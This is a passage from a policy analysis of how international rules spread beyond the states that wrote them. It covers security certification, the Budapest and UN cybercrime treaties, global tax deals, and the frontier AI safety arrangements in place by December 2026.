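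The Common Criteria are a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Some countries in the recognition arrangement issue certificates, and others only accept them. The method uses a scale from 1 to 7 to grade how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. At first, members accepted certificates up to level 4.

A product certified at a high level was not necessarily secure. Vendors could largely choose which security claims the laboratory would examine, so two firewalls certified at the same level might have passed different evaluations. Much of the work was reviewing documents, and it could take so long that the vendor released a newer version before the certificate arrived. American officials also doubted that laboratories in different countries did comparable work at the higher levels.

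In 2014 the members narrowed what they had to accept. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the laboratory used a specification, including detailed tests, that members had written together for that type of product. For other products they recognise only the checks up to level 2 and those on the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws. Some European countries continued to accept higher levels from one another under a separate agreement.

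This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth that Downs and his co-authors described, because the arrangement grew from five countries to about thirty and then required less of them. But the members also replaced vague grades with specific tests, which may have made the remaining certificates more informative.

### When testers, tests and members change

A regulator that trusted a foreign tester in 2019 cannot assume the tester is still competent in 2026. Under the EU–US agreement, the authorities that designate laboratories must audit them regularly. Common Criteria members also periodically review one another's certifying bodies.

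This work is easy to neglect because nothing visibly goes wrong when it stops. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes a separate programme in which regulators cooperate on inspecting makers of active ingredients. They readily share inspection plans but have made only moderate progress on sharing reports, and joint inspections have fallen by 50% since the previous reporting period. This fall could be a warning sign, because joint inspections are one of the few ways for regulators to watch each other work.

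The tests also become outdated, so the OECD revises its guidelines and withdraws old ones. In 2002 it deleted the traditional test for the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals that swallow it. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, the International Council for Harmonisation adopted a new version of its stability guideline in 2026. Regulators that met the entry test with the old version now have a new one to put into their rules. Common Criteria certificates normally expire after five years, which is a long time for software and would be even longer for the frontier AI models that some governments have tested jointly.

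Bilateral agreements are harder to keep current because either side can refuse to update them. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland during a wider dispute between them. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, although the devices had not changed.

Before it left the EU, the United Kingdom participated in the International Council for Harmonisation through the EU. It then became an observer and later a full member, according to *MHRA (UK) now also a full ICH Member*, while the other members carried on as before. It also had to negotiate its own agreement with the United States on medicine factories to replace the EU's. Its new trade deal with the EU recognises inspections but does not remove the need to retest batches.

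A member may also stay in a scheme but do less. In 2019 the United Kingdom, a founder of the Common Criteria arrangement, stopped issuing certificates but continued to accept those issued by other members. The arrangement survived because laboratories in other countries could take over the work. None of the three shared schemes has yet lost the United States or the EU, and companies seek the tests largely to sell in those markets.

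## When outsiders write a rival rule

States that cannot accept a club's rule, or resent having had no say in it, sometimes write their own. Governments have done this with cybercrime, where a UN treaty now covers much of the same subject matter as an older European-led convention, and many of them are trying to do the same with corporate tax.

### Who stayed out of the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking, give their police certain powers to collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The members of the Council of Europe, a legal and human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated it with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States.

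Other states can join only by invitation. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, explain that the Council of Europe examines an applicant's criminal law and human rights safeguards. Every existing party must then consent, and two-thirds of the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve.

The convention has still spread widely. In May 2026 it had 82 parties, and 13 other states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). More states have used its text than have joined, with about 85% drawing on it when drafting their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

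Several large states declined to join, for different reasons.

| State | Role in drafting | Main objection | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Took part | Access to data across borders | Proposed a UN treaty and signed it in 2025 |
| South Africa | Took part and signed | Sovereignty | Never ratified Budapest, signed the UN treaty in 2025 |
| India | None | Exclusion from the drafting, and access to data across borders | Signed the UN treaty in September 2026 |
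| China | None | Preferred a treaty made at the UN | Signed the UN treaty in 2025 |
| Brazil | None | Exclusion from the drafting | Joined Budapest, and signed the UN treaty in 2025 |

Russia objected to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking its government, if someone with legal authority over the data consents. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the convention, argued in Just Security that the objection was a pretext. Ministers at a G8 meeting in Moscow had agreed to the same principle in 1999. In his view, Russia wanted a treaty that would let governments control what their citizens read and had little interest in helping foreign police.

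Seger spent years defending the Budapest Convention, so he is not neutral, but the Russian drafts support him. Russia's 2021 proposal for a UN treaty would have criminalised "incitement to subversive activity" and extremism.

India's case is harder to interpret. According to EU Cyber Direct, India had largely aligned its laws with the Budapest Convention but thought it discriminatory to be asked to join a treaty it had not helped write. It shared Russia's worry about Article 32 and thought the convention did not commit states firmly enough to helping one another. IDSA (2019), an Indian defence institute, added that accession was only by invitation and that membership had two tiers. Dawn's *Why Pakistan is not joining global forum on cybercrime* (2020) reported that Pakistan's government had told a court that its intelligence agencies had reservations.

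### From a Russian draft to a UN treaty

Russia pressed for a UN treaty at a crime congress in 2010 but got only an expert group, which met seven times over the next decade without agreeing that a treaty was needed. In 2013 a draft study by the UN's drugs and crime office recommended a new convention. Supporters of the Budapest Convention, mainly Western, rejected the idea, and the UN never formally adopted the study, according to GI-TOC (2024), a research group on organised crime.

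Russia then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations. India voted in favour and Brazil abstained. Many developing countries had their own reasons to back such proposals, since cybercrime harms them and they often lack the means to fight it, according to an article in Lawfare.

The Western states had opposed the negotiations, but they took part and shaped the result. Over eight rounds from 2022 to 2024, they and their allies resisted Russia's list of political offences and insisted on human rights safeguards. In the last round Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes to try to delete the safeguards, and only about twenty countries sided with it each time. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

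### What the UN treaty took from Budapest

The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) compares the two texts article by article.

| Subject | Taken from Budapest | Added or changed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Computer system, computer data, service provider, traffic data, subscriber information | "Information and communications technology system" replaces "computer system" | |
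| Offences | Illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data and with systems, misuse of devices, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material | Grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, money laundering | Copyright infringement |
| Police powers | Preserving data, ordering its production, search and seizure, collecting traffic data in real time, intercepting content | Seizing the proceeds of crime | |
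| Cooperation | A contact point open at all hours, and help with preserving, obtaining and intercepting data | Detailed rules on extradition, from earlier UN crime treaties | Access across borders under Article 32, and newer tools for getting data directly from service providers |

Eight of the Budapest Convention's nine offences appear, more or less unchanged, among the UN treaty's eleven. The UN treaty left out the clause that Russia and India had objected to, so India's signature doesn't show whether it cared more about that clause or about taking part in the talks.

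Parties to the Budapest Convention can ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime, whereas parties to the UN treaty can ask only for evidence of the offences it lists and of other crimes that carry a possible sentence of at least four years.

The UN treaty is still far from taking effect. As of 4 December, it had 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Two-thirds of EU members have signed, as have Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but the United States has not. States can sign until 31 December 2026.

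The three ratifications also show how reservations can weaken a copied text. Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam all rejected the clause that would let another party take them to the International Court of Justice, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a record kept by the Dutch government. Qatar also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and its social values. The Council of Europe had singled out the articles on grooming and intimate images as the ones that added value to the UN text. Although Russia started the process, it also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

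### The rights critique and the reply

Human rights groups and technology companies urged governments to reject the UN treaty because they fear that repressive governments will use it to obtain data about critics abroad. If a country punishes insulting its president with five years in prison, for example, the offence meets the treaty's definition of a serious crime, and the country could ask another party for an exile's messages.

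Critics think the safeguards are too weak to stop this. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for free expression, objected that the treaty's list of protected rights leaves out privacy and equality. The UN's own human rights office complained that the article on police powers names safeguards, such as review by a judge, but lets each state decide when to apply them. Security researchers also worry that the offence of illegal access could cover people who test systems for weaknesses.

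Defenders reply that the safeguards go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties. A government may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, and another article says the treaty cannot be read as permitting the suppression of free expression. Defenders can also point out that the powers come from Budapest, which allows cooperation on an even wider range of crimes. ARTICLE 19 is consistent in its criticism, since its 2022 paper *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* also found that Budapest failed to strike the right balance.

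The defenders are mostly right about the text, but the critics have a good point about the membership. A state can join Budapest only after a review of its laws, whereas any UN member can join the UN treaty, and Iran, North Korea and Russia signed on the first day. The same power to demand data is riskier when such governments hold it. The right to refuse a request helps only if the state receiving it is willing and able to refuse, and a small country may find it hard to refuse a powerful neighbour. The Council of Europe called the agreement a major political achievement but also said that the critics' concerns about misuse remained valid.

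The content may still change. To get agreement in 2024, negotiators put off the rejected offences that Russia had proposed to talks on a supplementary protocol, which begin in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia wants to cover extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The EU, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence.

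A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Adopting one without consensus would take a two-thirds vote of the parties, so the states that ratify early will have the most say. Western governments that sign but delay ratifying could leave that vote to others.

### Why many developing countries took tax to the UN

The OECD has long written the model on which governments base many of their tax treaties. In 2013 it and the G20 group of large economies began a project to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. They completed the main standards in 2015. The next year they opened an "Inclusive Framework" to other governments, which could take part in later decisions on an equal footing if they committed to four of those standards. The framework now has more than 140 members.

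In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members of the OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework accepted a two-part deal. One part was a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, calculated separately for each country. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the group owes a top-up of about €10 million, less an allowance for staff and equipment there. The subsidiary's country can collect the top-up first if it has passed a suitable law. Otherwise the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it, and if that country does not, other countries where the group operates can.

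The other part would have moved some taxing rights over the largest companies to the countries where their customers are. It would have covered only groups with revenue above €20 billion, and countries would have had to give up their own taxes on digital services.

Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not accept the deal. Nigerian officials argued that the €20 billion threshold left out most companies doing business in Nigeria, and objected to binding arbitration of disputes. The African Tax Administration Forum, which represents the continent's tax authorities, had asked for a minimum rate of at least 20%, because many African countries tax companies at 25% to 30%.

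The process also drew a complaint much like that of the countries that copied the Basel standards. Most developing countries had joined after the OECD and the G20 set the agenda, and many had too few tax officials to follow dozens of technical meetings. In a 2023 report, the UN Secretary-General found that the OECD's rules often did not meet these countries' needs.

African governments took the issue to the General Assembly, where they could win a majority. In November 2023 its economic committee voted 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention. The EU countries, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. A year later the Assembly approved terms of reference by 119 votes to 9, and this time the EU countries abstained. The terms call for commitments on the fair division of taxing rights, on taxing very wealthy individuals and on illicit financial flows. They also provide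 for an early protocol on taxing services sold across borders.

### The American carve-out

In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States, and in February the United States walked out of the UN tax talks as well. Congress also considered an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American groups from parts of the deal's minimum tax, and Congress dropped the proposal.

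The Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of a "side-by-side" package. From the 2026 tax year, other countries cannot use the headquarters rule or its backstop to charge a top-up on groups with an American parent. A country can still collect a domestic top-up on profits that such a group earns there.

The United States argues that it already has minimum taxes of its own, but its tax on foreign profits lets a company pool its results across countries. A group that pays 5% on €100 million in one country and 25% on €100 million in another pays 15% on average. It would owe no top-up under pooling, but about €10 million under the OECD method.

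The United States threatened to tax foreign investors and won a carve-out from the rule within a year. Nigeria and Kenya could make no comparable threat, so they turned to a body where each country has one vote.

The minimum tax is in force in the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and elsewhere, but the plan to reallocate taxing rights has stalled. The OECD published a draft treaty in October 2023 that would need ratification by countries holding 600 of 999 points. The United States holds 486, so it can block the treaty alone. The UN negotiators are due to submit their convention and two protocols to the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The convention would then need ratifications, and the home countries of many of the companies it is meant to reach might not join.

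### Objections to the text and to the drafting

Being left out of the drafting explains some of the refusals, but Russia and South Africa both helped to write the Budapest Convention and still stayed out. Brazil, by contrast, complained that it had no part in writing the treaty, which it saw as biased towards the West, but later joined with the text unchanged. States may therefore drop such complaints as more countries join, or as they find that they need the cooperation.

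Helping to write a treaty can also give a state a reason to join it. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge Indonesia to ratify the UN treaty partly for this reason. A rival rule is therefore useful even when it adds little, because governments can present it at home as their own.

Russia objected to the content of the club's rule and got the negotiation it wanted, but lost most of the arguments about the new text. Holding the talks at the UN made it easier to start a rival rule but did not give Russia control over it, partly because the club's members brought a tested draft. In tax, the objectors have a larger majority and many of them agree on what they want, so the OECD's text is less likely to survive intact.

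### Overlapping and incompatible rules

Two rules overlap if a state can obey both, and they are incompatible if obeying one means breaking the other. Lawfare reported that early critics of the UN cybercrime treaty feared it would fragment the fight against cybercrime. So far it overlaps with the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe expects that most Budapest parties could apply the UN treaty without major changes to their laws, and that some states may join the UN treaty first and Budapest later.

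The UN negotiations even seem to have helped the Budapest Convention. More than ten countries joined it while the talks were under way, and it grew from 76 parties in August 2024 to 82 less than two years later. Some of these countries might have joined anyway, but the talks did not draw members away.

Overlap still means that governments have to staff two sets of meetings, and that an investigator can choose whichever treaty makes a request harder to refuse. The rules could also become incompatible. If the protocol made it a crime to spread false information, a state whose constitution protects such speech could not join it. The parties would then share rules on hacking but have opposing rules on speech.

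Tax rules are more likely to conflict because they divide revenue between countries. Suppose a foreign company with no office in Kenya sells €100 million of online services there and makes a profit of €20 million. Under the usual treaty rule, only the company's home country can tax that profit, and at 25% it collects €5 million. If a UN protocol let Kenya charge 5% of the sales, Kenya would also collect €5 million. The company would then pay half its profit in tax, unless its home country gave it credit for the Kenyan tax and so collected nothing.

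If both countries joined the protocol, they could agree which rule took precedence. If only Kenya joined, an existing treaty between the two countries would still forbid the charge, and Kenya would have to break that treaty, renegotiate it or give up the revenue. Thousands of such treaties are in force, and the difficulty of changing them favours the OECD's approach even where most governments would now choose another.

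The minimum tax need not conflict with a UN convention in this way. A country can top up large groups' tax to 15% and also sign a UN text on wealthy individuals or illicit flows. The two tracks could overlap on some subjects but be incompatible on taxing cross-border services.

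## Which frontier AI safety rules small groups have adopted so far

Small groups of states, the UN and China all began work on frontier AI rules at about the same time, in 2023, whereas the UN voted to negotiate another cybercrime treaty 18 years after the Budapest Convention. Most of the AI rules the small groups have agreed on are voluntary. Only the EU's law currently binds the companies that build the most capable models.

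| Rule | Who adopted it | Legal force in December 2026 | Take-up beyond the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network's principles | Nine countries and the EU | None | No new members by July 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | 16 AI companies | None | Four more companies |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | The G7 | None | 25 company reports in the first round |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories | Treaty, not yet in force | No signatory from outside the negotiations |
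| EU duties on general-purpose models | 27 EU states | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU |

### The evaluation network

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards hold. Two government institutes that test the same model in different ways may get different results, and then neither can rely on the other's.

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the network's evolving priorities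 and stressed that public trust helps people adopt AI. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025.

The network has run three joint tests.

| Test | Leaders | What they tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | One Meta model, on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a given text, and several languages | Small differences in set-up could change the scores |
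| Early 2025 | Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom | Two models with downloadable weights, in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and by type of harm |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

The second test was the most informative about safety. According to Australia's Department of Industry, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the institutes wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers, so part of the variation between languages may come from the grading.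 The United States is the only member missing from the department's list of participants.

Australia's Department of Industry reported that the third test had two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the one on cybersecurity. The institutes used existing public tests and gave more weight to what they learned about testing methods than to the models' scores.

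In February 2026 the members set out eight points on which they agreed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Report methods and choices openly enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the settings to the purpose, which may be to find the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
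4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. Describe each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. Give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
8. Consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures.

These principles cover how to test and report, but not which models a government should test, what result would be too dangerous, or what should happen to a model that does badly. An institute could follow all eight without having the power to stop a release.

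The members also listed questions they had not settled, such as whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how harm would occur. By July 2026 three institutes had published answers to other questions on the list. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform. Singapore's recommended that tests of a whole AI system measure both the outcome and how the system reached it.

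The network finished its first guidance document that month at its meeting in Seoul. The document is for independent evaluators and builds on a publication by the US standards agency, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The members will work on agents next.

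Any evaluator can use the guidance, so its influence may spread beyond the network's members, which were still the same ten in July. The network met at India's AI summit in February, but neither India nor China is a member.

### The Seoul company commitments

The network grew out of a statement that governments issued at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the same summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Four more signed later, including the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax.

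Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before training and releasing them. It would also set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless reduced. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. It would publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

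METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025. Eight of the twenty companies that adopted the rule had not published one, although publication is the easiest step for outsiders to check. Compliance is much harder to judge because no outside body is responsible for enforcing the thresholds. Each company also chooses its own, so two companies can both keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

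The commitments reached Chinese developers, as few other small-group rules have. This may have been easier because companies could sign without their governments joining.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code.

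The result is a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. A company describes what it does under each of the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers under the company's name. The OECD states in a disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot use its report to show that it meets, for example, the EU's rules.

*OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) lists 13 companies that committed to the reporting framework at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen reports under the framework appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the first round ended with 25. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center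 for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

The OECD launched a simpler second version of the framework that month. It has different questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them, and it now covers agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Many of the other participants are small firms that use AI, and one is a preparatory school. This makes the framework broader, but a higher count will be weak evidence that it covers the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

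Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process by joining its Friends Group, which Japan launched in 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Joining does not oblige them to require anything of their companies.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is still the only party. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three from members.

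The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories in October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Fifteen were Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Switzerland. The others were the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All 21 had taken part in the negotiations, so no outsider had signed. Several other participants had not signed, including Australia, Mexico and Argentina.

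Parties must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality and accountability. People must be able to challenge decisions an AI system makes about them, and to know when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must assess the risks to human rights and democracy, and must be able to ban particular uses. A conference of the parties will review how well they do this.

The convention matters less for frontier AI safety than its legal status suggests. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it inside the company could therefore fall largely outside the convention.

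Parties also choose how to cover private companies, by applying the treaty's provisions to them directly or by taking "other measures". Norway declared that it would apply the provisions, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU, the only party so far, said it would rely on its own AI Act, so the treaty adds little there to what companies already have to do.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

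The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put such models on the EU market have had to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before that date.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

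The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks developers to write a risk framework, set levels of risk in advance and send the Commission a report on each model. It names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but developers now have to explain themselves to a regulator.

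Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Every developer that sells models in the EU must still obey the Act, whether or not it signed.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

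These powers make the EU's rules the strongest of the five, but they are very new. A company's signature on the code is evidence of adoption, but it will take some time to learn whether the Commission can judge a frontier model's safety well enough to secure compliance.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's work on AI includes every member state but creates no duties for companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies through a resolution adopted by consensus. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes the resolution as one of the UN's steps towards a global framework.

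The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. It is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

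The consensus did not hold in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States can't block the panel, but it hosts most developers of the most capable models, so the panel may find it harder to get information about those models if the US government objects to its work.

### What China proposes and what it objects to

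China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, first issued in 2023, gives development and security equal weight and calls for governments to reach open and fair arrangements through dialogue. China resubmitted the initiative to a UN commission in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). Xi Jinping made a similar case in a speech about a "just and equitable" system at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

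China has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders and reports that the UN Secretary-General attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

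Eight more countries signed by the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 37. One of them, Georgia, has also signed the Council of Europe convention, so states do not yet have to choose between the two projects. The new body has broad aims, covering cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" development, and has not set safety duties for frontier developers. The same conference produced action plans on cooperation and on ethics (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026).

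Chinese officials object to groups that leave some countries out. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reported that in August, after American demands that countries choose sides, the foreign ministry opposed "bloc confrontation" in AI and any attempt to force such a choice. On 16 November a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian.

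China seems to object mainly to small groups in which it has no seat. In September the Chinese and US governments set up a dialogue on AI. When a reporter asked whether this showed a shift towards the American approach, the ministry answered that the UN was still the main channel but that it was willing to talk to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" together (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026), although a group of two governments drafting rules for everyone would be very small.

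China also has its own safety guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September, updates a classification of risks and recommends technical and administrative responses. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on the need to prevent AI from "getting out of control". China and the evaluation network's members therefore share some concerns, though they work on them separately.

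### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI and said the United Kingdom would seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the evaluation network or the G7. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

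- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worries most that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. No state has adopted the Compact yet. It has no agreed text, and the guardrails do not specify who would choose the independent experts or what those experts could see.

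The proposal was only days old in early December, so the best guide to how the United States and China will receive it is their earlier statements. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Donald Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks but called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX". Burnham, who was about to meet Trump, presented Britain as an "honest broker" with a measured approach. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A short set of principles that leaves enforcement to each government would fit that position better than a new regulator would.

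China endorsed the Compact's central idea in general terms in October, when Wang said that AI's development should remain under human control. But China may still prefer to settle the matter at the UN. Reporting incidents and admitting independent experts would also require more of both countries than a statement about human control, because their developers would have to reveal information that each side wants to keep from the other.

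G20 leaders normally agree their non-binding declarations by consensus. In November 2025 the other members issued one in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit. The Compact might therefore go ahead if the United States refused to join, but it would then lack the government with the most direct power over the leading developers.

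## Whether frontier AI safety rules could spread by the same routes

If governments agree a Manchester Compact, or if the evaluation network's members agree something stronger, the rule will still have to spread to states that did not help write it. The earlier cases suggest six conditions that make this easier. Because there are only a few cases, and some rules spread without meeting all six conditions, the table is a rough guide to where AI rules are likely to stall.

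| Condition | What happened in earlier cases | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out is costly | Refusing the WTO package meant losing market access, and every GATT member accepted it. India loses little by blocking the e-commerce agreement. | Partly met. Companies want to sell in the EU, but a government pays no penalty for having no rules. |
| The rule is simple enough to copy | Basel I reached more than 120 countries. Outsiders took about a third of Basel II. | Partly met. A government can copy a threshold or a reporting duty, but not the skill to test a model. |
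| The founders comply | Britain delayed its Basel III rules partly because the United States had. | Doubtful. In 2025, eight of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework. |
| Entry has a clear test | EU countries entered the medicines annex one by one, as the FDA approved their inspectors. | Not met. The evaluation network's principles include no test of a newcomer's regulator. |
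| One state cannot block the receiving body | The UN voted to start cybercrime talks over 60 objections. A single objection can keep an agreement out of the WTO rulebook. | Met only by bodies that cannot bind unwilling states. |
| Outsiders cannot build a rival | Small countries copied the Basel rules. Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty. | Not met. China has founded its own AI organisation. |

A particular worry is whether the founding states would follow their own rules. In 2023 the United States ordered developers to report very large training runs, but it revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

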